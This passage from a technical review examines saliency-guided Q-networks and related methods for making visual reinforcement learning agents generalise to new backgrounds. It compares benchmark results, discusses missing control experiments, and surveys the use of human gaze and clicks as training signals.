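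Hansen and Wang use the overlay in a method called SODA (soft data augmentation). The encoder processes the overlaid image, and a small extra network learns to predict the clean image's features from the encoder's output. The clean features come from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. If the prediction is accurate, the overlaid photograph hasn't destroyed the information in the clean features. The actor and critic train only on clean images, because learning a task from overlaid ones is harder.

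SGQN keeps this arrangement but changes the target. The decoder gets the features of the overlaid image and has to predict the saliency mask of the clean one:

$$L_{SL}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{BCE}\big(M_\theta(f_\theta(\tau(o)),a),\;M_\rho(o,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the encoder. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. For each input number, the decoder outputs a probability $p$ that the mask keeps it. The loss is $-\log p$ if the mask does keep it and $-\log(1-p)$ if not.

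Only 5% of the mask is ones when $\rho=0.95$, so a decoder can get a fairly low loss without using the image. Predicting $p=0.05$ everywhere gives an average loss of about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 everywhere. To get below 0.20, the decoder needs some information about where the important pixels are. Only the encoder can provide this information for each frame, so training also pushes the encoder to preserve the location of those pixels when a random photograph covers half the signal.

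The other comparison method, SVEA (stabilised Q-value estimation under augmentation), puts the altered images into the critic's loss instead. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, start from the observation that strong alterations often make reinforcement learning unstable. They trace part of the trouble to the target, meaning the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Earlier methods altered the next image as well, so the target jumped around depending on which alteration it happened to get. SVEA computes the target $y$ from the clean next image only, and asks for the same answer on the clean and the altered version of the current one:

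$$\tfrac12\big(Q(o,a)-y\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(Q(\tau(o),a)-y\big)^2.$$

Bertoin and colleagues point out that masking also alters an image, so the consistency loss is related to SVEA, just as mask prediction is related to SODA. The big difference is that SVEA alters the image with a randomly chosen photograph, while SGQN uses the critic's own gradients to determine which pixels to mask.

### The order of updates

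The algorithm that Bertoin and colleagues give for soft actor-critic repeats the following cycle at every time step:

1. The agent takes one action, and the result goes into the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps.
3. It computes the masks from the current critic and updates the critic on $L_Q+\lambda L_C$.
4. It updates the actor in the usual way.
5. On every second time step, it also updates the network on the mask-prediction loss, with a learning rate of 0.0003 instead of the 0.001 used elsewhere.

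The masks are therefore never more than a step or so out of date. An image sampled twice from the replay buffer will generally get two different masks, because the critic has changed in between.

After training, the agent needs only the encoder and the actor to choose its actions. If the decoder is kept, it outputs a predicted saliency map in the same forward pass as the action. Bertoin and colleagues consider this a bonus and call the agent "interpretable by design". But the decoder was trained to reproduce the output of guided backpropagation, so its maps can't be expected to describe the critic any better than guided backpropagation does.

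### A virtuous circle?

Bertoin and colleagues argue that the two losses reinforce each other. The consistency loss makes the critic rely on a limited set of pixels, which increases the contrast in its gradients and sharpens the saliency map. A sharp map has fewer stray background pixels, so it is a better label for mask prediction. Mask prediction then gives the encoder features that are insensitive to scenery. A critic using those features is less likely to respond to irrelevant pixels, so its next map improves further.

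The training is circular, so this explanation depends on the first saliency maps. Bertoin and colleagues assume that these maps are reasonably good, but an untrained network has random weights, so its saliency map is close to noise.

The paper addresses this question in an appendix. Early in training, the saliency map is noisy, so the mask keeps pixels scattered evenly over the image, which amounts to random subsampling. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so the scattered ones are probably enough to work out the Q-value. A rough calculation supports this. If a random mask keeps 5% of the input values, and each location has nine of them, then about 37% of locations keep at least one. That is around 2,600 points, which should be plenty to see roughly where a walker's legs are.

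According to the appendix, the ordinary critic loss still penalizes inaccurate Q-values whatever the mask looks like. Many critics fit the training data equally well, and the consistency loss only helps select one of them.

This explains reasonably well why training doesn't fail in the first few thousand steps. It explains less well why the saliency map should settle on the walker's body rather than, say, its shadow, which moves with the body and also predicts the reward. If the critic's gradients happened to highlight the shadow early on, the consistency loss would strengthen that emphasis, and mask prediction would train the encoder to locate shadows. Bertoin and colleagues present their reasoning as a discussion and didn't test it by starting an agent with deliberately bad maps, so it remains possible that training reinforces a map's mistakes.

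### How well does it work?

The main experiment follows the usual protocol of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, with five tasks and 500,000 training steps. Bertoin and colleagues ran every method five times with the same network architecture. They compared SGQN with SODA, SVEA, plain soft actor-critic, and two methods, RAD and DrQ, that crop or shift the training images slightly but never change the scenery. SGQN, SODA and SVEA all use the same random overlay, so better photographs can't explain SGQN's advantage over the other two.

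On "video easy", SGQN averaged 906. SODA and SVEA tied for second with a printed average of 836, though SODA's five task scores average 840. There isn't much room left to improve on this setting, and SGQN was within 11 points of the best competitor on three of the five tasks.

On "video hard", the methods come apart:

| Task on "video hard" | SODA | SVEA | SGQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 312 | 385 | 739 |
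| Walker, standing | 736 | 747 | 851 |
| Ball in cup | 381 | 498 | 782 |
| Cart-pole | 403 | 401 | 544 |
| Finger | 309 | 307 | 822 |
| Average | 430 | 468 | 748 |

The lead averages 280 points and is far larger than the spread between runs on most tasks. The other methods barely worked, with averages between 119 and 129. These results are from 2022, and later methods score higher on the same benchmark.

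The comparison depends on Bertoin and colleagues having rerun the rival methods fairly, and the reruns appear fair, at least on "video easy". Hansen and colleagues' five scores for SVEA with random overlay average 848, close to the 836 that Bertoin and colleagues obtained. The largest gap is on the finger task, where the original score is 808 and the rerun gave 723, but SGQN scored higher than both, at 956.

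SGQN scores 544 on the cart-pole here but 569 in the mask-threshold experiments, for what should be the same setting. Both scores are well above those of the competing methods, so the discrepancy matters little.

A more important detail is the action repeat, the number of time steps for which the agent holds each action. Following earlier work, the main experiment used 8 for the cart-pole, 2 for the finger and 4 for everything else. Bertoin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 4 throughout. SGQN's score on the finger task dropped from 822 to 540 on "video hard", and its overall average from 748 to 688. SVEA's average also dropped, from 468 to 437, so the ranking did not change. But changing a setting unrelated to vision moved one score by nearly 300 points, which is a good reason not to read too much into any single score from this benchmark.

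### What does each loss contribute?

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents with only one of the two losses to separate their effects. The table gives averages over the five tasks. The last column is the "video hard" score divided by the score in the training scene, a rough measure of how much skill the agent keeps.

| Agent | Training scene | Video easy | Video hard | Kept on "video hard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
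| Soft actor-critic | 543 | 321 | 126 | 23% |
| With the consistency loss only | 781 | 647 | 362 | 46% |
| With mask prediction only | 940 | 789 | 375 | 40% |
| With both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 | 80% |

The base agent is weak even in the training scene. Without distractions, it scored 287 on the walking task and 284 on the ball-in-cup task, so it hadn't really learnt either task. Bertoin and colleagues correctly report that SGQN improves on it by 493% on "video hard", but part of that improvement comes from simply learning the task. Mask prediction alone raises the training average from 543 to 940. The last column partly corrects for this, and there the gain is from 23% to 80%.

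Either loss on its own roughly triples the "video hard" score. An agent with only the consistency loss never trains on an altered background. It learns from one fixed scene and its own saliency maps, yet its score rises from 126 to 362. So the loss does more in a real network than the four-pixel example might suggest. But 362 is still far below 747, possibly partly because background contributions cancel. The experiments don't settle whether this is the case.

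Neither loss alone beats the method most similar to it on "video hard". Mask prediction scored 375, while SODA, which predicts features instead of masks, scored 430. The consistency loss scored 362 against 468 for SVEA, though SVEA had the advantage of the photographs. The comparison with SODA suggests that saliency masks are not simply a better training target than features.

Using both losses improves the agent's score by more than the sum of their separate gains. Alone, they add 236 and 249 points to the base agent's score. Adding both gains to the base score would give 611, but the agent trained with both losses scores 747. The effect is strongest on the ball-in-cup task, where the agent scores 190 with the consistency loss, 203 with mask prediction and 782 with both. It almost vanishes on the standing task, where the agent already scores around 700 or more with either loss alone.

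To test whether any two losses of this kind would have the same effect, Bertoin and colleagues combined SVEA and SODA in a single agent. It averaged 801 on "video easy" and 401 on "video hard", below SVEA alone on both. On the ball-in-cup task it scored 211, while the two methods scored 498 and 381 separately. So combining losses isn't enough, and something about SGQN's two losses makes them work well together.

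This is what one would expect if the virtuous circle were real, but it isn't direct evidence that the consistency loss helps by providing cleaner masks as labels. One could test that by using masks from an agent trained with the consistency loss as labels for an agent trained without it. The published support consists of example images in which the attributions look sharper with the consistency loss than without it. Another possible explanation is that the consistency loss controls what the critic uses in the training scene, while the overlaid photographs help the encoder cope with new scenes. An agent might then need both even if neither improved the other.

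The base agent's scores are also slightly inconsistent between tables. On the finger task, soft actor-critic scores 206 on "video easy" and 13 on "video hard" in the comparison of methods, but 382 and 20 in the ablation. Its average across tasks is therefore 286 or 321 on "video easy", and 125 or 126 on "video hard". This doesn't affect the conclusions about "video hard", but the percentage improvement over the base agent on "video easy" depends on which table is used.

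### Robot arms, and the limits

Bertoin and colleagues also tried SGQN on two simulated robot-arm tasks, reaching for a red disc on a table and inserting a peg into a box. Each task had three test scenes with new colours and textures. They trained for 250,000 steps with $\rho=0.95$, without any tuning. For these tasks they replaced the photographs with random convolutions, which scramble colours and textures.

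On the reaching task, SGQN kept most of its training score in the test scenes. It went from 31.8 in training to an average of 24.9 in the test scenes, while SVEA fell from 32.2 to $-6.1$ and SODA from 31.8 to $-39.9$.

On the peg task, SGQN had the best test average, 64.4 against 38.6 for SVEA, but its results varied widely between scenes. In two scenes it scored 110.7 and 154.6, not too far below its 183.9 in training. In the third it scored $-72.0$, the worst of the four methods, including plain soft actor-critic, while SODA scored 16.9. Bertoin and colleagues suggest that the colours and textures of this scene are particularly difficult, and they call for further investigation. The average obscures this complete failure, which would matter more to a robot's operator than the average does.

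Bertoin and colleagues expect the method to perform poorly where the agent needs nearly every pixel to predict the value, since the mask removes most of them. They argue that such cases are rare because real images are highly redundant. They also expect attribution methods other than guided backpropagation to work, but used those only to inspect trained agents. All their agents choose continuous actions, and they leave algorithms for discrete actions to future work.

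"Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning" also concedes that no theory links a lower consistency loss or mask-prediction loss to a smaller generalisation gap, so the case for SGQN is entirely experimental. It also describes attribution maps as "strongly grounded in an anthropomorphic point of view" of what a visual policy should be. A person looking at the walker expects the legs to matter and the sky not to, and tuning the threshold $\rho$ by eye builds in that expectation. The expectation is obviously right in these tasks, but choosing a threshold this way would be much harder in a task where people don't know in advance which pixels matter.

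## How much of the improvement comes from the saliency map?

SGQN beats SVEA by 280 points on "video hard", but the saliency map is only one of the differences between them. SGQN also has a decoder, which is trained in a separate phase. According to *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023), SGQN has about 1.6 million more parameters than the base agent, an increase of a quarter. A fair test of the map would change only the map. The published ablations don't quite do that, but some come close enough to be informative.

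### What SCPL adds to SGQN

SCPL (salience-invariant consistent policy learning; Sun et al., 2025) builds on SGQN. SGQN's consistency loss compares the Q-value of the full image with that of the masked image, and SCPL's value-consistency module applies this loss to augmented images as well as clean ones.

The overlay addresses the weakness seen in the four-pixel example, where the critic could reach zero loss with weights of 0.75 and −0.75 on the two background pixels because their contributions cancel when both pixels are white. Suppose the overlay blends in a photograph that is white at pixel 3 and black at pixel 4. The blended image has $x_3=1$ and $x_4=0.5$, so the background contributes $0.75-0.375=0.375$. If the mask still keeps pixels 1 and 2, the loss on this image is 0.14. The loss is zero on both the clean and blended images only if both background weights are zero.

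SCPL also has a dynamics model, which trains the encoder to predict the consequences of an action from an augmented image. Its last component is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actor's action distributions for the original and the augmented image. SGQN has no such penalty. Sun and colleagues found a high divergence between action distributions in the training and test scenes for both SVEA and SGQN, so making the critic consistent had evidently not made the actor's behavior consistent.

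### A bound on the lost return

Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the policy penalty. If a new background changes the image but not the underlying state, the physics or the reward, it can lower the return only by changing the agent's actions. Limiting how much the actions change therefore limits how much return is lost.

In a standard form of this argument, $\varepsilon$ is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action distributions for the original and the altered image. (Total variation is the biggest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any set of actions.) If each reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

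$$|J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)|\le\frac{\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the same policy acting on altered images. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is there because a single bad action can cost the agent all its future reward, and the other because it can make a bad choice at every step. The constants differ between versions of the result.

The bound is very loose. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the right-hand side is $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$, while the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.01. It also requires the policy to be consistent on the test images, but training can enforce consistency only on the augmented ones. Finally, it compares the agent only with itself, so a useless policy that ignored the image would still have $\varepsilon=0$.

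*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also relates the generalisation gap to changes in the policy and in the encoder's features. It reports small changes for SODA and SVEA on most tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the high divergence that Sun and colleagues found for SVEA. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as small. Either way, the theory is about keeping actions stable, and a saliency map is only one possible way to do that.

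### The parts of SCPL

On "video hard", SCPL averages 853 over the usual five tasks, against 747 for SGQN. With the value-consistency module alone, it averages 733.

So SCPL's saliency component alone does no better than SGQN. The other 120 points appear when Sun and colleagues add the dynamics model and the policy penalty, neither of which needs a saliency map. The components might reinforce each other, as SGQN's two losses seem to, so saliency may still contribute to those 120 points. But SCPL's lead over SGQN is not evidence that its saliency guidance is better.

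The score of 733 doesn't isolate the effect of saliency either, because the module also trains the critic on augmented images. SVEA does that without a saliency map and scores 467 in the same table. The 266-point difference would be a large effect of saliency if the two agents differed in nothing else, but the scores probably come from different code bases. The table's 467 and 747 exactly match the averages that Bertoin and colleagues reported in 2022, with the decimals cut off, so Sun and colleagues probably copied them. A better control would be SCPL's own module with the augmented images but without the masks.

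### Better augmentation closes much of the gap

The most useful evidence on this comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. They wanted to promote their own method, T2RD, but they also gave several older methods a richer set of augmented images. For each batch, the algorithm picks either the random overlay or random convolution with equal probability. These are the "video hard" scores with the overlay alone and with the mixture:

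| Task | SVEA, overlay | SVEA, mixture | SGQN, overlay | SGQN, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger | 335 | 650 | 822 | 746 |
| Cart-pole | 393 | 592 | 544 | 596 |

SGQN's lead shrinks from 487 points to 96 on the finger task and from 151 to 4 on the cart-pole. On the cart-pole, the standard deviations between the five runs (123 for SVEA and 92 for SGQN) are too large to rule out a real difference in either direction. SVEA narrows the gap without a saliency map, a decoder or an extra training phase.

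Wang and colleagues suggest that more varied images may interfere with saliency maps, which would explain SGQN's drop on the finger task from 822 to 746. This seems doubtful. The 822 is Bertoin and colleagues' original figure, and Zhou, Wu and Tan, in *PQDA*, list only 710 for SGQN on that task. The drop could simply reflect variation between laboratories. The same explanation won't work for SVEA, since its published scores with the overlay alone are all between 307 and 353.

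Saliency does appear to help a lot when the overlay is the only augmentation. On the finger task, SGQN scores 822 with the overlay alone, while T2RD scores 464 with the overlay and 833 with the mixture. Saliency guidance may substitute for some of the variety that the training images lack. This rests on two tasks, though. Wang and colleagues give no scores for SVEA or SGQN with the mixture on the walking task, where SGQN led SVEA by 354 points. T2RD did train with the mixture there and scored 444, against SGQN's 739 with the overlay alone.

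### When something other than the background changes

The case for SGQN depends heavily on tests with replaced backgrounds. SVEA does better than SGQN in the "color hard" setting, where the colours of the body and the scenery both change. It averages 889 to SGQN's 845 over the five tasks in Wang and colleagues' table, and 646 to 593 in Zhou and colleagues' table, which has a slightly different set of tasks. This makes sense because a mask that keeps the walker's legs and removes the sky doesn't protect against a change in the colour of the legs.

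Results are similar when the image itself is degraded. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight tasks while the picture switched between rain, snow, haze, blur, noise, low light and heavy compression. SVEA averaged 390 and SGQN 348, but the results varied widely by task. SVEA scored 649 to SGQN's 354 on the cart-pole, while SGQN scored 287 to SVEA's 60 on a harder version of the finger task.

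Published results for simulated robot arms conflict. Sun and colleagues report that SGQN averages 36.7 in easy altered scenes and 42.0 in hard ones, below SVEA's 48.5 and 46.7. Bertoin and colleagues had earlier found SGQN well ahead of SVEA on both of their robot tasks. Sun and colleagues ran SGQN with only three seeds, and as competitors they had less reason to tune it well. Bertoin and colleagues likewise had little incentive to tune SVEA.

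Only one of the four test scenes in Wang and colleagues' robot table adds new evidence. Overall, the table puts SGQN ahead of SVEA on reaching (17.2 to −10.1) and behind on inserting the peg (30.5 to 37.3), but in the first three scenes the averages for both methods match Bertoin and colleagues' own. In the fourth, SGQN has a small lead on reaching (−5.6 to −22.2), with wide error bars, and fails on the peg task (−70.9 to 33.2), where it had already collapsed in one of the other scenes.

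In the CARLA driving simulator, Sun and colleagues found that SGQN scored higher than SVEA (208 to 162, again with three seeds), the reverse of their robot results. This makes their robot results a little more credible, because a rival trying to make SGQN look bad would be unlikely to publish a result in its favor.

The same researchers also used the F1 score to measure how well each agent's saliency map overlaps with the task-relevant region of the image. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the region) and recall (the share of the region that the map highlights). SGQN scored 0.463 and SVEA scored 0.462.

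SGQN's maps overlap with the body almost exactly as much as SVEA's do, yet its average return on "video hard" is 747, compared with 467 for SVEA. This counts against the usual explanation that SGQN's training works by shifting the critic's reliance from the scenery to the body, since that shift should make its maps overlap with the body more than SVEA's do. F1 is a crude measure of overlap because it counts a pixel on the torso as much as one on the foot that touches the ground, and the maps may not describe the agents correctly. But on this evidence, better overlap does not explain SGQN's higher returns.

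### Learning a mask from the reward

If what matters is the mask, an agent could get one without an attribution method. Grooten and colleagues' method, MaDi (masking distractions), puts a small network called the Masker in front of the encoder $f$. For each frame the Masker outputs a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the agent multiplies the frame by these values before doing anything else:

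$$f\big(s\odot M(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the stack of frames. The Masker has three convolutional layers and about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the agent. It has no loss of its own and learns from the critic's ordinary loss. Unlike SGQN, MaDi keeps masking after training, so dimmed pixels never reach the actor.

MaDi needs augmented images, and a little algebra explains why. Suppose a background pixel has brightness $x$, the Masker multiplies it by $m$, and the critic gives it a weight $w$. It then contributes $wmx$ to the Q-value. If the overlay makes $x$ vary with variance $v$ while the correct answer stays the same, the pixel adds

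$$(wm)^2v$$

to the average squared error. Training can remove this error by reducing $m$. With a fixed background, $v$ is zero and the loss gives the Masker no reason to hide the pixel.

The critic could also remove the error by reducing $w$, which is the only way to remove it in SVEA. So augmentation already penalises reliance on the background, even without a mask. If the background pixels vary independently, their penalties add up, whereas the contributions in SGQN's consistency loss can cancel each other. In principle, SVEA could learn everything MaDi learns.

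The Masker seems to help in practice. In Sun and colleagues' table, MaDi scores 632 on "video hard" and SVEA scores 467. MaDi is essentially SVEA with a Masker, so the difference is fairly good evidence that masking helps, subject to the usual doubts about comparing runs from different papers. The 165-point gain is more than half of SGQN's lead over SVEA, and MaDi achieves it without computing saliency maps.

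Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that can take any value without changing the optimal policy or its Q-values. They conclude that the agent can safely mask distractions, but this only holds when it masks one pixel at a time. If thirty pixels show the walker's leg, changing any one of them leaves the leg recognisable, so each would count as a distraction, yet masking all thirty would remove the leg. Training on the critic's loss avoids this, because hiding the whole leg would make the Q-values less accurate.

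### Separating the figure from the background

Other methods split the picture into a foreground and a background. SMG, the method in *Focus On What Matters* (2024), has one encoder for each. A foreground decoder produces an image $o^+$ and a mask $M$, a background decoder produces an image $o^-$, and the network must rebuild the original frame from them:

$$o'=o^+\odot M+o^-\odot(1-M).$$

Here the mask comes from learning to reconstruct the image. The agent uses the foreground features to act and leaves the background features out.

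Zhou and colleagues use something much simpler in PQDA. Their method models each pixel's usual colours as a mixture of Gaussian distributions and counts the pixel as foreground if its current colour is improbable under that model. It stores the resulting mask with the frame in the replay buffer, so it computes each mask only once. During training, it randomly changes the foreground's colours and replaces the background with a photograph. It also trains the critic to give similar Q-values for the original and altered frames, using the current policy's action for the altered one.

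PQDA's mask contains no information about what the critic uses. It works because the benchmark's training background hardly changes, so the unusual pixels are mostly the moving body. A camera on a moving car would be harder because nearly everything in view changes, and a target that never moves could be mistaken for background. An attribution method doesn't have this limitation, so saliency guidance might have an advantage in these cases, but the standard benchmark doesn't test them.

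### Masks from segmentation models

A pretrained segmentation model can outline objects without training on the task. *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (2023) tested this approach on the same benchmark, with SVEA and SGQN among its baselines.

The newest version is Fang and colleagues' ACO-MoE. A vision-language model generates short descriptions, such as "orange stick figure", from a few clean frames, and the segmentation model SAM 3.1 uses these to mark the body in all the clean training frames. A separate network then learns to predict the mask from a damaged frame and repair the picture. The controller receives the repaired body on a plain background.

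When Fang and colleagues removed the training to repair the image, the "video hard" average fell by 10.5%, and when they instead removed the training to predict the mask, it fell by 57.4%. The second figure probably exaggerates the value of the mask, because the controller had trained on plain backgrounds and then had to handle full scenes. It still supports the basic premise of saliency guidance, that an agent benefits from knowing which pixels belong to the body, but it doesn't show that the agent's own gradients are a good way to find those pixels.

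### Who leads now?

Recent papers often replace the ball-in-cup task with cheetah run, in which a two-legged body has to run fast, so their averages are not comparable with those for SGQN and SCPL above. On the newer set of tasks, the published averages are:

| Method | Source of the mask | "Video hard" | "Color hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | None | 426 | 646 |
| SGQN | The critic's gradients | 590 | 593 |
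| SMG | Reconstruction of the image | 749 | 697 |
| PQDA | A model of each pixel's usual colours | 754 | 821 |
| ACO-MoE | A segmentation model | 797 | 806 |

ACO-MoE has the highest "video hard" score, but it had an unfair advantage because its training frames included the kind of distractions that the benchmark tests on. The other methods train in the clean scene and alter the images in their own ways. Fang and colleagues also trained their controllers for a million steps, twice the usual number. Excluding ACO-MoE, PQDA is first and SMG is 5 points behind, which is close to a tie. PQDA is ahead on four of the five tasks, and SMG wins cheetah run by 303 to 185.

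SCPL is missing from that table. Its average of 853 is for the older set of tasks, and is the highest on that set among the methods compared here. T2RD, though presented as state of the art, averages only 703 on that set, below SGQN. The two sets have four tasks in common, and on those PQDA averages 896, SMG 861 and SCPL 836. The numbers come from different papers, so the order isn't certain, but the methods without attribution do at least as well as the best saliency-guided one.

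SGQN's margin also depends on who reports it. On those four tasks, it leads SVEA by 279 points in Bertoin and colleagues' runs and by 197 in Zhou and colleagues' table. The smaller lead is still substantial and comes from a rival's paper, so SGQN's advantage on "video hard" isn't just an artefact of how its inventors ran their experiments.

The most recent method, *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026), uses no masks. It trains an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, and it requires the model's predictions to stay the same when the image changes. Over six tasks and seven kinds of visual change, the agent averages 778, compared with 726 for SVEA and 752 for SRM, which randomly removes parts of an image's frequency spectrum. None of the eight baselines uses saliency guidance, so it isn't clear how SGQN or SCPL would do on this broader test.

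### The controls that are missing

The most obvious missing control is a random mask of equal size. SGQN's consistency loss might help mainly because the critic has to cope with missing pixels, whichever they are. Choosing the 5% of pixels at random, with the rest of SGQN unchanged, would test this. SRM is loosely similar to this control, but it masks frequencies and lacks SGQN's other losses. It scores only 239 on "video hard" in Zhou and colleagues' table.

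In the four-pixel example, the saliency mask gives a consistency loss of 0.25, while a random mask that keeps two pixels does worse, with a loss of about 2.6 averaged over all six possible masks. Half of those masks remove pixel 2, which the critic needs, so training on that loss would teach the critic to rely less on useful pixels. But real images contain a lot of redundant information, and Bertoin and colleagues argue that a random scattering of pixels is enough to work out the Q-value early in training. If that remains true later, a random mask could do surprisingly well.

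Saliency masks also tend to form clumps, unlike randomly scattered pixels. Using the saliency mask of a different frame would keep the mask's size and general shape but break its connection to the current image. If SGQN scored nearly as well with these swapped masks, the precise location of the important pixels would hardly matter.

One could also replace the saliency map in both of SGQN's losses with a perfect mask, since the simulator can compute exactly which pixels the walker's body covers. A large improvement would mean that poor maps are limiting SGQN's performance. If the score stayed the same, the gradient maps would already be good enough for this purpose. Using PQDA's masks in the same two losses would compare the sources of the mask without also changing the augmentation and the rest of the agent.

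Finally, SGQN's extra network and longer training might explain part of its lead. Training a decoder of the same size to predict something unrelated to saliency, such as the clean image, would measure that part. SODA is a partial test because it predicts the clean image's features, but none of these comparisons combines that kind of prediction with SGQN's consistency loss.

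## How is human attention turned into a training signal?

SGQN finds the important pixels with the same network it is training, so a bad early map could misdirect the training. A person's attention doesn't depend on what the network has learnt, so it can provide an independent source of maps. But collecting it takes human time, and an eye tracker only records where somebody looked, not what information they used.

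### Collecting gaze and clicks

*AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) recorded the gaze of three amateur players on eight Atari games at 1,000 samples per second. The tracker itself was quite accurate, with an average error of 0.44 degrees of visual angle on a screen 44.6 degrees wide.

Reaction time is a bigger problem, because the game keeps running during the quarter of a second or so that a player needs to respond. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Breakout in which the player moves left to catch the ball but does so 287 milliseconds, or 17 frames, too late. The recording then pairs "left" with the wrong frame, and behaviour cloning learns from that pair.

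In both projects, the game therefore paused at every frame until the player pressed or held a key. The Atari-HEAD dataset contains 117 hours of play by four people on 20 games, with almost 8 million actions and 328 million usable gaze samples.

A real car or drone can't pause like this, which *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) gives as a reason for not comparing its method, GRIL, with AGIL. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people in real time for GABRIL, which trains a network's internal features on gaze. They slowed the Atari games to 10–20 frames per second and collected 1,160 minutes of play on 15 games, plus 71 minutes of driving in CARLA. They threw out episodes in which the person was distracted or performed badly.

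They collected new Atari data because behaviour cloning did poorly on Atari-HEAD in their preliminary tests, and they suspect that its players were not good enough. That suspicion is a bit odd, since the Atari-HEAD players matched or beat the world record in 8 of the 20 games. Perhaps expert frame-by-frame play is harder to imitate.

Clicks are a cheaper alternative to eye tracking and, unlike many glances, are deliberate judgements about relevance. In *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024), an annotator looks at a still image of a robot's workspace and clicks on whatever matters for the task. The software places a blurred spot with a standard deviation of 10 pixels around each click, on an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

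### The early methods

AGIL uses two networks. The first learns to predict a heatmap of the player's gaze from the game frames. The second chooses the action and has two branches, one for the full frame and one for the frame multiplied by the heatmap. The heatmap can resolve ambiguities in the demonstrations. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine may have identical enemies above it and to its left, and only the player's gaze reveals which one the player is targeting.

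With the heatmap, the network predicted the player's action correctly 61.6% of the time in Seaquest, up from 46.0%. Its Breakout score rose from 1.6 to 19.9, but its Freeway score rose only from 29.6 to 30.6 because the maximum is 34. Across Atari-HEAD's 20 games, the average gain in score was 115%, about half of which came from Breakout's 1,138% gain.

Saran, Short and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, tested whether AGIL's second branch helps merely by making the network bigger. They fed the plain image to both branches, and the network still beat ordinary behaviour cloning, so part of AGIL's gain does not come from gaze.

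Their own method adds no parameters and needs no gaze during play. It condenses the last convolutional layer into one map $f'$, normalised to add up to 1, and compares this with the gaze map $g$:

$$\text{CGL}(g,f')=\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\log\frac{g_{ij}+\epsilon}{f'_{ij}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. They call this a coverage loss, because it is meant to punish the network for missing a place where the person looked but not for also using other places.

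The formula also penalizes activity outside the gaze locations, though less heavily than it penalizes missing a gaze location. Suppose the gaze map over four cells is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,0)$. A network with equal activity in all four cells covers both gaze locations but still has a loss of 0.69, because activity in the other two cells reduces the share left for the first two. A network that nearly ignores the second location, with activity $(0.98,\,0.01,\,0.005,\,0.005)$, has a loss of 1.62.

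With 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, the coverage loss improved behaviour cloning by 95% on average, compared with 10% for AGIL. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues reran it on their own recordings, with baselines they had tuned themselves, the average gain was only 1.4%. A rival's rerun would be expected to show a smaller gain, but a drop this large suggests that the early gains reflected weak baselines as much as the benefit of gaze.

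People can also mark the image while a reinforcement learning agent trains. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces EXPAND, in which a trainer labels an agent's action good or bad and marks the relevant objects with boxes. An object detector and tracker reduce the trainer's work. EXPAND blurs everything outside the boxes in several ways and penalises any change in the Q-values. This penalty is nearly the same as SGQN's consistency loss, but uses a person's boxes instead of the gradient mask. Guan and colleagues report that EXPAND needed over 30% less human feedback than the alternatives.

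Other imitation learning methods use gaze differently. GRIL outputs a predicted gaze point alongside the action. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) adds a gating network that controls when the policy receives the gaze map. Gaze-modulated dropout randomly switches off features during training, with a lower probability near the gaze point.

Contrastive gaze training, which Biswas and colleagues introduced for driving in 2024, makes two altered copies of each image, the first with the irrelevant regions blurred and the second with the relevant regions blurred. The loss pulls the features of the original towards those of the first copy and pushes them away from those of the second. Like SGQN's consistency loss, it measures the effect of changing the pixels. The drawback is that the encoder has to process three images instead of one.

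### How GABRIL builds its mask

A single gaze point is a poor summary of attention, so GABRIL combines the points from neighbouring frames. For frame $i$, it computes

$$\bar g_i=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal{N}\big([x_{i+j},y_{i+j}],\;\gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\big),$$

where $(x_{i+j},y_{i+j})$ is the gaze point in frame $i+j$ and $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian spot centred on it. The setting $\gamma$ is the width of the spot for the current frame. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, spots from more distant frames are fainter and slightly wider. Rescaling the sum to lie between 0 and 1 gives the mask $g_i$.

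The mask includes past frames because people remember what they have just looked at, and future frames because people tend to look at things that are about to matter. Training can use future frames because it happens after the recording, and the finished agent doesn't need the mask.

For Atari, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.99. Suppose the player's eyes jump from one object to another, and the tracker records a point halfway between them, over empty space. In that frame's mask, the halfway point has a weight of 1. But if the player looked steadily at the first object before the jump, its weights add up to $0.7+0.49+0.343+\dots\approx2.3$, and so do the second object's if the player looks steadily at it afterwards. The mask therefore highlights both objects more strongly than the empty space, as it should.

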